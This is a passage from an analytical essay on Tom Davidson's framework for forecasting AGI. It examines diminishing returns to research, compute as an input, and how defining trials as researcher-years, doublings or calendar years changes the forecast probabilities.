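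The inputs to this calculation are very uncertain. Estimates of efficiency gains range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year when improvements at every stage of development are counted. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) put gains in the initial training of a model at about threefold a year. They also cite an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that later improvements, such as better prompting and tool use, add another factor of three, which brings the total to about ninefold a year.

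Among the inputs, staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Pairing the slowest efficiency growth with the fastest input growth gives r = 0.34, and the reverse gives 3.3. These are extremes, but an estimate of 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Since φ = 1 − λ/r, each value of r corresponds to a range of possible values of φ:

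| r | φ if λ = 1 | φ if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 3.3 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

An r above 1 is easy to confuse with a φ above 1. At r = 1.2, doubling the workforce eventually makes the technology 2.3 times as advanced, so the returns to research are more than proportional. But with a workforce of fixed size, the technology's percentage growth still slows, falling by 44% each time A doubles if λ = 1. The value of r matters especially when AI systems do the research themselves, but an r above 1 doesn't conflict with the first premise.

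The evidence that φ is below 1 is that efficiency hasn't accelerated as φ = 1 would require. Dividing two growth rates can't provide this evidence, because that method assumes steady growth from the outset and so can never produce a φ of 1 or more. If φ and λ were both 1 and research effort tripled every year, the growth rate of efficiency would triple every year too. A threefold gain in one year would be followed by a 27-fold gain in the next and a gain of nearly 20,000-fold in the year after. Even with λ = 0.5, the second gain would be almost sevenfold and the third 27-fold. No measurement of algorithmic progress shows anything close to this acceleration, so the conclusion that φ is below 1 holds even if the data contain large errors.

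Cunningham and colleagues report that two earlier studies of software progress, by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025), also put φ below 1. Its exact value is much harder to estimate. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed the statistical methods and tried them on US productivity, computer chess and other software. They warn that scarce data and closely correlated inputs and outputs can make the results highly uncertain or unreliable. When a workforce and a technology both grow smoothly, the data show little more than the ratio of their growth rates. Separating λ from φ would require periods in which the workforce rose or fell sharply while the technology level changed little.

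The answer also depends on whose work counts. Davidson's premise concerns all AI research, which he estimated was growing by about 11% a year rather than tripling. If efficiency tripled each year while the workforce grew by 11%, r would be about 10.5 and φ about 0.9. Each doubling of the workforce would then make algorithms more than a thousand times as efficient. More plausibly, another input was growing much faster and caused much of the efficiency gain.

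### Compute as a missing input

Compute is the obvious candidate. AI researchers need it to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If E is the compute available for experiments, the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = δL^λ E^κ A^φ,

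where κ (kappa) measures how much extra compute helps. Under steady growth, g_A = (λg_L + κg_E)/(1 − φ). Anyone who divides g_A by g_L alone credits researchers with progress that came from compute.

The error can be large. Suppose λ and κ are both 0.5, φ is 0, the workforce grows at 10% a year and compute at 50%. Technology then grows at 30% a year, so r appears to be 3, but the true return to labour, λ/(1 − φ), is only 0.5. When the workforce doubles, A rises eightfold if compute keeps growing at 50% a year, but eventually rises by only about 41% if compute stays constant. A forecast based only on researcher-years would be the same in both cases.

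*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses research organisations' spending to estimate how much compute contributes to AI progress. In a competitive market, a firm that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to how much that input contributes at the margin. American research organisations spend about 80% of the value they add on pay, which leaves an exponent of 0.20 for capital, including computers. The paper then tests this figure against records of AI progress instead of choosing the exponent that fits best. Computing resources doubled about every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled about every ten. An exponent of 0.20 explains this five-to-one ratio, provided the workforce contributed little growth of its own.

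The fit is worse for AI benchmark performance, which has improved much faster in recent years, doubling about every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest they may have underestimated the compute going into AI, because they assumed it was a constant share of all US computing. Revenue at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, rose from an amount equal to 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

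The exponent may also be too low for AI, since it comes from research organisations in general. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 151 image-recognition systems and found that a firm doing research with deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would be roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research today. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries have made up only about a third of the cost of developing a model at the leading AI companies. If r is 1 for all inputs together, doubling the number of researchers alone raises A by about 74% when labour's share is 80%, but by only 26% when it is a third.

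Even these figures assume that researchers can make up for missing compute to some extent. If every good idea needs a large experiment, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the attempt as inconclusive. In the wider economy, the missing input may bias the estimates the other way, making ideas seem harder to find than they are. Fort and colleagues mention recent proposals that a shortage of research capital, such as laboratory equipment, has made researchers less productive.

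Compute also affects the measurement of A. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that new algorithms improve large training runs by about 2.5-fold a year but small ones by only 1.5-fold. In the extreme case, new algorithms would add no capability once training runs stopped growing. But researchers may have favoured methods that suit large runs because runs were getting larger. Under a long compute shortage, they might learn to make better use of small ones.

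Davidson suggested defining a trial by labour and compute together. One way is to combine cumulative research effort, R, and the largest amount of compute used on one system, C, in an index R^a C^(1 − a), where a is the weight on labour. A 1% increase in both raises the index by 1%, so equal percentage steps still count equally. A 1% increase in only one raises it by less. The chance of AGI per step would need a new estimate, because Davidson's figure applies only to researcher-years.

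How quickly trials accumulate depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Suppose researcher-years grow by 11% a year, as in Davidson's estimate for the workforce, and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse give for the years since 2010. The index then grows by about 47% a year if labour has a weight of 80%, and nearly triples each year if labour has a weight of one third.

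## From steady progress to a breakthrough

Records of chips, crops and algorithms show roughly how far a doubling of research effort advances a field, but not how likely that advance is to produce AGI. To connect the two, Davidson assumes that each 1% rise in the technology level, A, has the same chance of producing AGI, however advanced the field already is.

Davidson gives two reasons. First, he is very unsure how far A has to rise before AGI appears. It might be tenfold, a thousandfold or a millionfold, and measuring the rise in percentage steps treats these possibilities evenly, because a rise from 1 to 10 contains as many 1% steps as a rise from 10 to 100. Second, each 1% rise seems to him to involve a similar amount of qualitative progress. If going from 1,000 to 1,010 brings as many impressive discoveries as going from 100 to 101, the two rises are equally likely to produce AGI.

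The obvious alternative is to assign equal chances to equal absolute increases in cumulative research effort. Going from 1,000 to 1,010 units of effort would then be ten times as likely to bring AGI as going from 100 to 101.

### The case against absolute steps

Davidson's main objection to defining a trial as an absolute increase in an input, such as researcher-years, is that nobody knows enough to justify it. He finds that this definition puts almost all the probability of AGI within a tenfold to hundredfold range of effort.

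Under the beta prior with one virtual success, the chance of no AGI after n trials is M/(M + n), where M is the median number of trials needed. The chance of AGI is therefore 25% at n = M/3 and 75% at n = 3M. Half the probability lies within this ninefold range, and 80% lies between M/9 and 9M, a little under two orders of magnitude. When R grows by 11% a year, as Davidson estimated for AI, ninefold growth takes 21 years. Someone who counted raw researcher-years in 1956 would therefore have had to give even odds that AGI would arrive within one particular period of about two decades. Davidson doesn't think anyone knew enough to single out such a period.

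This is a strong objection to counting raw researcher-years, but how strongly it applies to absolute steps in A depends on φ. If φ = 0, A rises in proportion to R and the numbers above stay the same. If φ = −2, A rises only with the cube root of R, so an 81-fold range of A corresponds to a more than 500,000-fold range of R. With R growing at 11% a year, crossing that range would take about 126 years, which is too wide a spread to call overconfident.

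Davidson also objects to what raw effort implies after a very long run of failures. After n failures, where n is far larger than the median M, the estimated chance of success on the next trial is about 1/n. If R grows by 11% a year, the coming year brings 0.11n new trials, so the chance of AGI in that year is about 10% whatever the value of n. It would still be about 10% after a thousand or even a million years of growing effort without success. Davidson calls this unreasonable, though he concedes that a forecaster could avoid it by splitting the weight between raw effort and some other rule.

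Davidson's remaining argument is about how often breakthroughs happen. Productivity growth hasn't sped up as the number of scientists has grown, and he thinks life-changing discoveries haven't become more frequent either, though he admits the claim about discoveries is more debatable. If that claim is right, each equal percentage increase in cumulative research effort has led to about as many discoveries as the last. If each equal absolute increase had done so instead, discoveries should have become more frequent as the number of scientists grew.

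How much this proves depends on the technology. The last doubling of chip density before 2014 added as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so with absolute steps it should have been as likely to lead to a life-changing product as everything before it. Yet the personal computer, the mobile phone and the web all came earlier, so absolute steps look clearly wrong for chips. But the productivity of a whole economy takes decades to double. With absolute steps, the rate of discoveries would only double over that time, and someone with only a general impression of the history of technology could easily miss such a change.

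### The choice of scale

The contrast between chips and national productivity points to a deeper problem, which is that the technology level has no natural unit. Whether its steps are percentages or absolute amounts depends on how we measure it.

Equal percentage steps in A remain equal if A is multiplied by ten, which leaves the percentages unchanged, or squared, which turns each 1% rise into a 2.01% rise. Taking logarithms turns them into equal absolute steps. If B is the natural logarithm of A, each 1% rise in A adds about 0.01 to B, whatever A's starting value. A forecaster who gave equal chances to equal percentage steps in B would therefore be making a very different prediction. Doubling B from 1 to 2 means that A rises from 2.7 to 7.4, while doubling B from 10 to 20 means that A rises from about 22,000 to 485 million.

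Chess ratings show that this is a practical problem. In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, with draws counted as half a win. A program that gains 100 points multiplies its odds against any given opponent by about 1.8, whatever its starting rating. Repeated gains of 100 points are therefore equal percentage steps if strength is measured by odds, and equal absolute steps if it is measured by rating. Neither is the true scale of chess ability. AI researchers face the same choice of scale. Algorithmic efficiency can double repeatedly, but a test score of 60% can't double even once because the maximum is 100%.

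The argument for doublings still holds after a change of scale if both of its premises change together. In terms of A, each doubling of effort multiplies the technology level by a fixed factor, and equal percentage rises have equal chances of reaching AGI. In terms of B, each doubling adds a fixed amount, and equal additions have equal chances.

The problem is that the two premises use different scales. The evidence that φ is below 1 comes from measures such as transistor density, crop yields and algorithmic efficiency. Davidson's view that equal percentage increases bring similar amounts of qualitative progress comes from a general sense of how often important discoveries occur. The argument works only if the quantity that rises by a fixed percentage with each doubling is also the one whose percentage steps are equally likely to bring AGI, and the growth model doesn't guarantee that.

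Defining A so that the second premise is automatically true would only move the uncertainty to the first premise. If a field counted as advancing by 1% whenever it passed through a fixed chance of AGI, data on chips or corn would no longer support the first premise, because nobody has measured those fields on that scale.

### Fixed bars and broken records

Another way to test the premise is to leave A aside and ask what sort of discovery AGI would be.

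Thomas Edison's laboratory tested thousands of plant materials in its search for a light-bulb filament. Suppose that one material in 10,000 would have worked and that the laboratory tested them in random order. The first thousand tests have a 9.5% chance of success. If they fail, the next thousand also have a 9.5% chance, because past failures don't change the chance that each remaining material will work. If the first 10,000 tests fail, doubling the total to 20,000 has a 63% chance of success. When each project has the same known chance of clearing a fixed bar, equal amounts of effort have equal chances of success, so each doubling is more likely to succeed than the last.

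This is true even if research has diminishing returns. In Kortum's model, researchers draw ideas from a fixed pool, and it takes more and more draws to improve on the best idea so far. But each draw has the same chance of meeting a given threshold, because the share of ideas good enough to meet it never changes. A forecaster can therefore accept economists' view that ideas are getting harder to find and still measure effort in raw researcher-years, provided that AGI is a fixed threshold and the chance of meeting it is known.

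Doublings are the right unit if every record, meaning a result that beats all earlier ones, is equally likely to be AGI. As in Kortum's model, n independent draws produce roughly ln n records, so each doubling of the number of draws adds about 0.69 records on average. If each record had a 7.4% chance of being AGI, each doubling would have about a 5% chance of producing it, except during the first few draws, where the approximation is rough.

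AGI would certainly be a record of some kind, since no earlier system could do all that it does. But it is doubtful that all records are equally likely to be AGI, because the best of a million draws is far better than the best of ten. If we knew the level required for AGI, every record below it would have no chance of being AGI, and the first one above it would be certain to be. Treating all records as equally likely makes sense only for someone who has very little idea what that level is.

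The same ignorance can lead from the fixed bar to doublings. Suppose the filaments are the same as before, but Edison has no idea whether one material in a thousand would work or one in a billion, and gives equal probability to each tenfold range in between. A long run of failures would gradually rule out the higher success rates. Before any testing, he would give each doubling in the number of tests about a 5% chance of success, except near the two ends of the range.

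### Not knowing how hard the problem is

Ignorance about difficulty therefore supports giving each doubling an equal chance, even without any economic argument. Imagine workers digging a tunnel through a mountain of unknown thickness. Each digs one metre a year and the rock never gets harder, so there are no diminishing returns. But if they think the tunnel could be anywhere from ten metres to ten thousand kilometres long, they may reasonably think it as likely to end between 100 and 200 metres as between 1,000 and 2,000.

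The same reasoning applies to AGI. Suppose AGI will take between a thousand and a billion researcher-years, and every order of magnitude in this range is equally likely. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution because it is flat on a logarithmic scale. A millionfold range contains about twenty doublings, so each has about a 5% chance of reaching AGI. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, used this kind of reasoning in 2014 to estimate the value of research on problems of unknown difficulty.

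Davidson's first reason for percentage steps, his uncertainty about the scale of the task, is much the same argument. It is arguably stronger when applied directly to R, because we can count researcher-years but not A. Applying it to both causes no conflict, because if A = kR^m, a distribution that is flat across orders of magnitude of R is also flat across orders of magnitude of A.

Uncertainty can span many orders of magnitude without being spread evenly across them. Suppose a forecaster thinks one million researcher-years is the most likely requirement and draws a bell curve around it on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. About 95% of the probability lies between 10,000 and 100 million researcher-years, but the doubling around one million has a 12% chance, while the doubling around 100 million has only 1.6%. To give every doubling an equal chance,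 the forecaster must also judge that nothing favours the middle of the range over its ends.

A log-uniform distribution also needs an upper limit, so even a forecaster who claims to know nothing about the difficulty of AGI has to say how difficult it could possibly be. The choice has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose researchers have already put in a million researcher-years without success. If AGI could take at most a billion, ten doublings remain and the next one has a 10% chance of producing it. If the limit is a trillion, the chance is 5%, and raising the limit another thousandfold lowers the chance to 3.3%.

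Davidson uses a log-uniform distribution in one of his calculations for compute. The lower limit is 10²¹ arithmetic operations, roughly what it would take to run something like a human brain for two weeks. The upper limit is 10⁴¹, an estimate of all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution. He sets aside a 20% chance that AGI needs more than the upper limit, which leaves 4% for each of the twenty orders of magnitude between the limits. By 2020 the largest training run had already covered 2.7 of them without producing AGI, so the chance for each remaining one rises to about 4.5%. If the largest run in 2036 costs $100 million, it covers another 3.3 orders of magnitude, and the chance of AGI by then is 15%. If it costs $100 billion, it covers another 6.3, and the chance is 28%.

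The chance per step goes up after failure in this calculation, whereas in Davidson's main model it goes down.

### Three meanings of "equal chances"

Someone who says that all doublings are equally likely to bring AGI could mean any of three things.

Equal chances could mean that, before the research begins, each doubling looks equally likely to be the one that reaches AGI. This is the log-uniform view. If there are twenty doublings with a 5% chance each and the first ten fail, the eleventh has a 10% chance, because the probability is now divided among ten doublings instead of twenty.

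Equal chances could mean that each doubling has a known 5% chance of reaching AGI, given that the earlier ones have failed. Failure then doesn't change the next doubling's chance, just as a die that has not yet come up six is no more or less likely to do so on the next roll. The chance that ten doublings all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Equal chances could also mean, as they do for Davidson, that each doubling has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each failure lowers the estimate of that chance. If the estimate for the first doubling is 5% and the prior includes one virtual success, the estimate for the eleventh, after ten failures, is 3.3%.

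| What is equal | Chance for the 1st doubling | Chance for the 11th, if ten have failed | No AGI after 10 doublings | No AGI after 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance as seen from the start | 5% | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Known chance, given earlier failures | 5% | 5% | 60% | 36% |
| Unknown chance, revised after each failure | 5% | 3.3% | 66% | 49% |

Davidson's central inputs give a first doubling of almost exactly this size. At the 4.3% annual growth he uses for calibration, cumulative effort doubles in about 16.5 years. With a starting chance of 1/300 a year, the chance of AGI in that time is 5.2%, and the chance that ten doublings all fail is 65%. (Davidson himself puts the first doubling at about 6%.)

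The three views differ most when there is a point by which AGI seems almost certain. Davidson gives the example of someone who is sure that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ operations and 90% confident that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If they treat each tenfold increase as a trial with an unknown chance of success, they have to give AGI a better than even chance by 10²³. The beta prior has such a long tail that leaving only 10% beyond 10⁴⁰ requires putting much of the probability near the beginning. A log-uniform distribution would give AGI a 13.5% chance by 10²³. Davidson advises against using his framework in such cases.

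Without an upper limit, the long tail also produces odd-looking results. Davidson considered a case in which the number of AI researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. Each doubling of R then takes about twice as long as the one before, leaving a 41% chance of no AGI even after 1.2 million years of effort. He regards a long tail as a merit, since AGI might be extremely hard to develop.

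Davidson argues that the choice between these views makes little difference to forecasts over a decade or two. He compares them using calendar years as trials. With a starting chance of 1/300, he gets a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 if the yearly chance is unknown, 5.2% if it is known, and 5.3% if, as seen from 1956, every year has the same chance. With a starting chance of 1/100, the figures are 8.9%, 15% and 16%.

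However, the 5.3% and 16% don't allow for the failures up to 2020, although Davidson presents them as if they did. If each year from 1956 had a 1% share of the probability, 64 years of failure would leave 36% of it. The next sixteen years would hold 16 of those 36 points, which makes the chance of AGI by 2036 about 44%, not 16%. The same correction raises 5.3% to 6.8%. Davidson's conclusion therefore holds reasonably well for his central starting chance but fails for his high one. The 44% isn't a serious forecast, because an even spread at 1% a year implies that AGI is certain within a century of 1956, which hardly anyone would have claimed. But it shows that different meanings of "equal chances" can give very different probabilities.

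### Breakthroughs that need many steps

In all three versions, AGI could arrive in the very first doubling. Many people find this absurd. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on an electric light bulb for centuries without producing one, because they had no source of electric current. Humphry Davy could make a wire glow by the start of the nineteenth century, but a cheap, long-lasting bulb required decades of improvements to pumps, materials and generators. On this view, an invention has almost no chance at first and becomes nearly inevitable once the last missing piece is in place, so a constant chance per trial is too high early on and too low at the end.

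Edison's search for a filament looks much more like a series of equal trials, but only because other people had already done most of the work. Epoch AI lists the assumption of a constant chance among the main weaknesses of Davidson's framework. Davidson accepts that AGI will come in stages that build on one another, and he discusses the problem further in his reply to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two philosophers who reviewed his work.

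His simplest answer is to start the count later. If AGI was impossible in the first ten years of the field, the count can begin in 1966 and ignore the earlier failures. He admits this isn't fully satisfactory, because the chance would have risen gradually rather than jumping from zero in a single year.

A better answer is to model the separate achievements directly. In Davidson's conjunctive model, AGI requires several achievements, such as human-level vision, language, planning and social skills, which researchers can complete in any order. Each has its own unknown chance of success in each trial, and AGI arrives when the last one is complete.

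Suppose AGI requires two parts, each with a starting chance of 1/100 a year. Each part has about a 50% chance of being finished within a century, so there is about a 25% chance that both will be. The ordinary model, with a starting chance of 1/300 a year, gives the same chance of AGI within a century. But the chance of finishing both parts in the first year is only 1 in 10,000. The annual chance of AGI therefore starts far lower in the two-part model, then overtakes that of the ordinary model after a few decades. Davidson finds this pattern more realistic.

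Adding parts in this way raises the forecast for the coming years slightly. The chance of AGI by 2036 goes from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Davidson keeps the chance over the first century the same in each case, so any probability the model removes from the early years moves to later ones. He defends this by saying he had already allowed for AGI's many parts when he chose a starting chance as low as 1/300. Someone who hadn't allowed for them should first lower the chance over the century. Matching the models over 500 years instead of 100 can also turn the small increase into a decrease, if AGI has many parts and a very low starting chance.

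Davidson's sequential model is stricter, because researchers have to complete the steps in order and can finish at most one per trial. It has no simple formula, so he had to simulate it. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI takes about fifty years to overtake the ordinary model's. More steps keep the chance low for longer, but Davidson rejects any version in which the number of steps alone makes AGI very unlikely for more than about sixty years, because he thinks nobody in 1956 knew enough to rule out AGI for that long.

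These tests all use calendar years, but the two-part model works equally well with doublings. Suppose the ordinary and two-part models both give a 34% chance of AGI within ten doublings. In the ordinary model, the chance per doubling starts at 5% and slowly declines. In the two-part model, it is 1.6% for the first doubling, 3.4% for the second, 4.7% for the fifth and 4.3% for the tenth. The objection is therefore very damaging for the first doubling or two, but much less so for later ones. It matters most if the count begins when the field is tiny, because a handful of researchers can then complete several doublings in a few years.

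All of this assumes that the parts are independent, meaning that progress on one is no evidence about the others. Davidson calls the assumption fairly unrealistic. If a field had quickly solved 997 of a thousand problems, most people would expect the last three to be solved soon. The model ignores those successes and bases its forecast only on the failure so far to solve the remaining three. One advance also often helps with several problems. Neural networks, for example, transformed image recognition after 2012 and later did the same for translation and speech recognition.

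Whether the unsolved problems are independent matters far more once someone claims to know how many remain. In Davidson's calculation with Laplace's starting chance, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% with one unsolved problem, 0.8% with three and 0.03% with five. The drop is proportionally smaller by 2120, when the corresponding chances are 61%, 22% and 8%.

Davidson also argues that the forecast doesn't depend on research literally being a series of trials. One can treat the same formula as a curve that directly describes one's beliefs about how much effort AGI will take. He thinks that replacing it with any other curve based on the same judgements about difficulty, past failure and future growth would change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two. He says the argument isn't conclusive, and lists eleven families of curves that he looked at only briefly.

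Independent trials have another weakness, which adding more steps doesn't fix. People join a field and investors fund it partly because its recent results are good. Rapid growth in the number of AI researchers is therefore evidence that earlier research went well, and Davidson acknowledges that none of his ways of counting researcher-years accounts for this. A doubling of effort that follows impressive results probably has a better chance of reaching AGI than one that a government funds without such results, but the rule gives both the same chance.

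## Which assumptions support which unit

Davidson's two premises specify how fast returns to research diminish and how the chance that an advance produces AGI changes as the field matures. A formula containing both quantities shows which values make doublings the right unit and which favour researcher-years or calendar years.

### One formula for both premises

Suppose each one-unit rise in the technology level A has a small chance, cA^(−s), of producing AGI. The exponent s sets how this chance changes as A grows. At s = 0, the step from 1,000 to 1,001 is as likely to produce AGI as the step from 100 to 101. At s = 1, it is a tenth as likely, so equal percentage increases in A have equal chances of producing AGI, as Davidson's second premise requires.

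The constant c is unknown, like the chance per trial in the beta prior. Failures lower the estimate of c but don't affect how trials are spread over time, which depends only on s, φ, λ and the size of the workforce.

The idea production function gives the number of units that A gains in a year, δL^λ A^φ. Multiplying this by the chance per unit gives the chance of AGI per calendar year:

cA^(−s) × δL^λ A^φ = cδL^λ A^(φ − s).

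In a field with φ = 0.5, λ = 1 and s = 1, each researcher adds twice as many units a year at A = 400 as at A = 100. But each unit is only a quarter as likely to produce AGI, so a year of one researcher's work is half as likely to produce it as at A = 100.

To get the chance per researcher-year, set λ = 1 and divide by L, which leaves cδA^(φ − s). If φ is below 1, A = kR^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is cumulative effort. Substituting this for A and dropping the constants makes the chance per researcher-year proportional to

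R^(−(s − φ)/(1 − φ)).

Each doubling of R multiplies A by 2^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ). Each doubling therefore contains 2^m times as many units of A as the one before it, and each unit has 2^(−ms) times the chance. Multiplying the two, each doubling contains 2^(m(1 − s)) times as many trials as the last.

### Four exact cases

Four combinations of assumptions give a simple unit:

| Assumptions | Chance per calendar year is proportional to | Unit with equal chances |
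|---|---|---|
| s = 1, φ below 1, λ = 1 | L/R | A doubling of cumulative effort (log effort) |
| s = φ, λ = 1 | L | A researcher-year (raw effort) |
| s = φ, λ = 0 | A constant | A calendar year |
| s = 1, φ below 1, λ = 0 | 1/t, where t is the field's age | A doubling of the field's age (log of calendar time) |

With s = 1 and λ = 1, the exponent of R is −(1 − φ)/(1 − φ), which is −1 for every φ below 1. The chance per researcher-year is then proportional to 1/R, so every doubling of R has the same chance of reaching AGI.

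When s = φ, A cancels out of the formula. For example, if advances come twice as fast but each is half as likely to be AGI, a researcher-year is as likely to produce AGI as it was before.

Both calendar cases need λ = 0, which would mean that ten thousand researchers make progress no faster than one. The evidence is against this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and cites work by Jones and Williams suggesting that λ is above 0.5. At λ = 0.75, a workforce ten times as large makes progress 5.6 times as fast. Calendar years can still be a good approximation when the workforce grows steadily, because doublings of R then come at regular intervals.

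Davidson supports percentage steps in compute with the same two premises. He replaces R with C, the compute used in the largest training run so far, and assumes that A rises only when C does. Oddly, this means that no trials take place until a training run sets a new compute record, however many researchers are at work. He would have preferred to count all the compute ever used in AI research, but found that harder to measure and forecast.

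To compare the two inputs, he uses OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 doublings. With 11% annual growth, R doubled about once in the same period, so he treats one doubling of researcher-years as worth about five doublings of compute. Like the simplest estimates of r, this comparison attributes to researchers gains that probably came partly from compute.

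### Between the exact cases

Most values of s and φ fit none of these four cases. For example, when s = 0 and φ = 0.5, every unit of A has the same chance of producing AGI, and each doubling of effort quadruples A. If A goes from 1 to 4 in one doubling, a gain of 3 units, it goes from 4 to 16 in the next, a gain of 12. Each doubling therefore contains four times as many trials as the one before. If each unit of raw effort were a trial instead, each doubling would contain only twice as many.

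If s stays at 0 but φ is −1.5, roughly the estimate for the US economy, each doubling of effort raises A by only 32%, so it contains 1.32 times as many trials as the previous one. The tenth doubling contains about 12 times as many trials as the first, compared with 512 times for raw effort and about 262,000 times at φ = 0.5. When returns diminish this strongly, equal absolute steps in A give a result much closer to log effort than to raw effort.

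These differences strongly affect the forecast after a long run of failures. With one virtual success and s below 1, the chance that the next doubling produces AGI eventually settles at 1 − 2^(−m(1 − s)). That is 75% for s = 0 and φ = 0.5, 50% for raw effort, and 24% for s = 0 and φ = −1.5. Davidson objects that raw effort keeps a forecaster hopeful however long the failures last. This objection therefore applies to every s below 1, though with less force as s approaches 1. At s = 1, the chance keeps falling towards zero.

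### When AGI might never come

If s is above 1, each doubling contains fewer trials than the one before, and the total number of trials may be too small to produce AGI. With s = 1.5 and φ = 0.5, the number of trials halves with each doubling. If the first doubling has a known 5% chance of producing AGI, the second has about 2.5% and the third about 1.3%. Even infinitely many doublings have a combined chance of just under 10%, which leaves about a 90% chance that AGI never arrives.

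When s is above 1, hiring more researchers would bring forward the remaining chance of success without increasing it. Adding up cA^(−s) over every future value of A gives cA^(1 − s)/(s − 1), where the A in the result is the current technology level. This total doesn't depend on the workforce or φ. At s = 1 or below, the total is infinite, so AGI is certain to arrive eventually if A keeps rising without limit.

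Someone might choose an s above 1 if they think any general method for building AGI is probably simple enough to find early. Davidson instead allows for failure by giving some weight to a separate hypothesis that AGI is impossible. If that weight starts at 20%, and trials are percentage increases in researcher-years, the lack of AGI by 2020 raises it to 28%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.7%, compared with 7.9% if he gives impossibility no weight. His approach treats AGI as either impossible or equally likely in early and late doublings, whereas an s above 1 makes the chance per doubling fall gradually.

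### Davidson's three ways to count researchers

Davidson compares three definitions of a trial based on researchers:

- **One researcher-year.** A year with twice as many researchers contains twice as many trials.
- **A 1% increase in one year's workforce.** The number of trials in a year is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers working in it, and the count starts afresh each year.
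- **A 1% increase in cumulative effort.** This is the unit he uses in his forecasts, where a year's trials depend on how much its work adds to all the work before it.

Counting each year's workforce on a logarithmic scale allows for diminishing returns within a year but not between years. Doubling the workforce from 1,000 to 2,000 researchers adds only 10% to that year's trials, but a constant workforce of 1,000 completes as many trials in its hundredth year as in its first. With cumulative effort as the unit, that constant workforce would complete fewer trials each year than the year before.

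Davidson thinks the yearly-workforce definition gives plausible results but has no simple connection to the growth model. The combined formula supports the second point, because no values of s, φ and λ make the chance per year proportional to the logarithm of L. The definition also depends on the unit used to count the workforce. Ten researchers produce some trials if counted as individuals, but none if counted as one team, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

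The three definitions give very different forecasts for a growing field. Suppose a field starts with ten researchers, its workforce and cumulative effort both grow by 11% a year, and each definition gives AGI a 25% chance in the first century. With one virtual success, the probability falls as follows:

| Trial | Years 1–50 | Years 51–100 | Years 101–120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | 0.2% | 24.8% | 48% |
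| 1% increase in one year's workforce | 10% | 15% | 6% |
| 1% increase in cumulative effort | 14% | 11% | 4% |

Measuring effort in raw researcher-years puts almost half of the probability into the twenty years after the first century. Davidson considers this kind of spike overconfident.

Using raw effort as the unit doesn't make AGI more likely in every year, however. In this example, the chance is about one in a million in year 1, one in 5,000 in year 51 and 2.7% in year 101, and it eventually levels off near 10%. The spike also depends on a growing workforce. If the workforce is constant, every year adds the same number of researcher-years, so raw effort gives the same forecast as calendar years.

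Davidson prefers cumulative effort because it avoids the spike, lets the yearly chance decline after a long run of failures, and follows from his two premises. The first two reasons concern what a sensible forecast should look like, and they also apply to the yearly-workforce definition. Only the third, which connects cumulative effort to the growth model, favors it over the yearly workforce.

### Absolute steps and researcher-years

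Davidson mentions two ways to justify raw researcher-years, one of which is to keep equal chances for equal percentage steps in A and set φ to 1. This is consistent with the formula, since s and φ are then equal. He rejects this option because he sees no empirical support for φ = 1 and because φ would have to equal 1 exactly.

The other is to keep φ below 1 and give equal absolute steps in A equal chances. This works only if φ = 0, because at s = 0 the chance per researcher-year is proportional to R^(φ/(1 − φ)). At φ = 0.8, roughly the estimate for chip density, this chance rises with the fourth power of R, so each doubling contains 32 times as many trials as the last. At φ = −1.5, it falls as R grows.

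Justifying raw researcher-years as the unit therefore requires an equally exact value of φ whether the steps in A are absolute or percentage. Davidson objects to this exactness only for φ = 1.

The difference also affects his argument about the spike. If R grows by 11% a year, using raw researcher-years as the unit puts half of the probability into a period of about 21 years. Using absolute steps in A makes that period about 11 years at φ = 0.5 but about 53 years at φ = −1.5. Someone who finds the spike implausible therefore has good reason to reject raw researcher-years, but much less reason to reject absolute steps in A if returns to research diminish strongly.

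### How exact the assumptions must be

Equal amounts of raw effort carry equal chances of reaching AGI only if s and φ are equal. That looks like an unlikely coincidence, because nothing in the growth model connects how knowledge affects further discovery, which φ describes, with where AGI is likely to lie on the scale of progress, which s describes.

A search for ideas that clear a fixed bar, however, makes them equal automatically. In Kortum's model, the best of n draws grows in proportion to n^(1/θ), so φ = 1 − θ. The number of draws needed to raise A by one unit is then proportional to A^(θ − 1), which is the same as A^(−φ). If each draw has the same chance of being AGI, the chance per unit of A is also proportional to A^(−φ), so s = φ whatever θ is. A forecaster who thinks of AGI as a fixed bar can therefore count raw effort without relying on a coincidence. (The unknown height of the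 bar can still lead back to doublings, through the prior for c.)

Log effort needs s to be exactly 1 but works for any φ below 1. That is a real advantage, because estimates of φ vary so widely between fields. But if s is slightly different from 1, the value of φ matters again. The next table gives the number of trials in the tenth doubling for each trial in the first:

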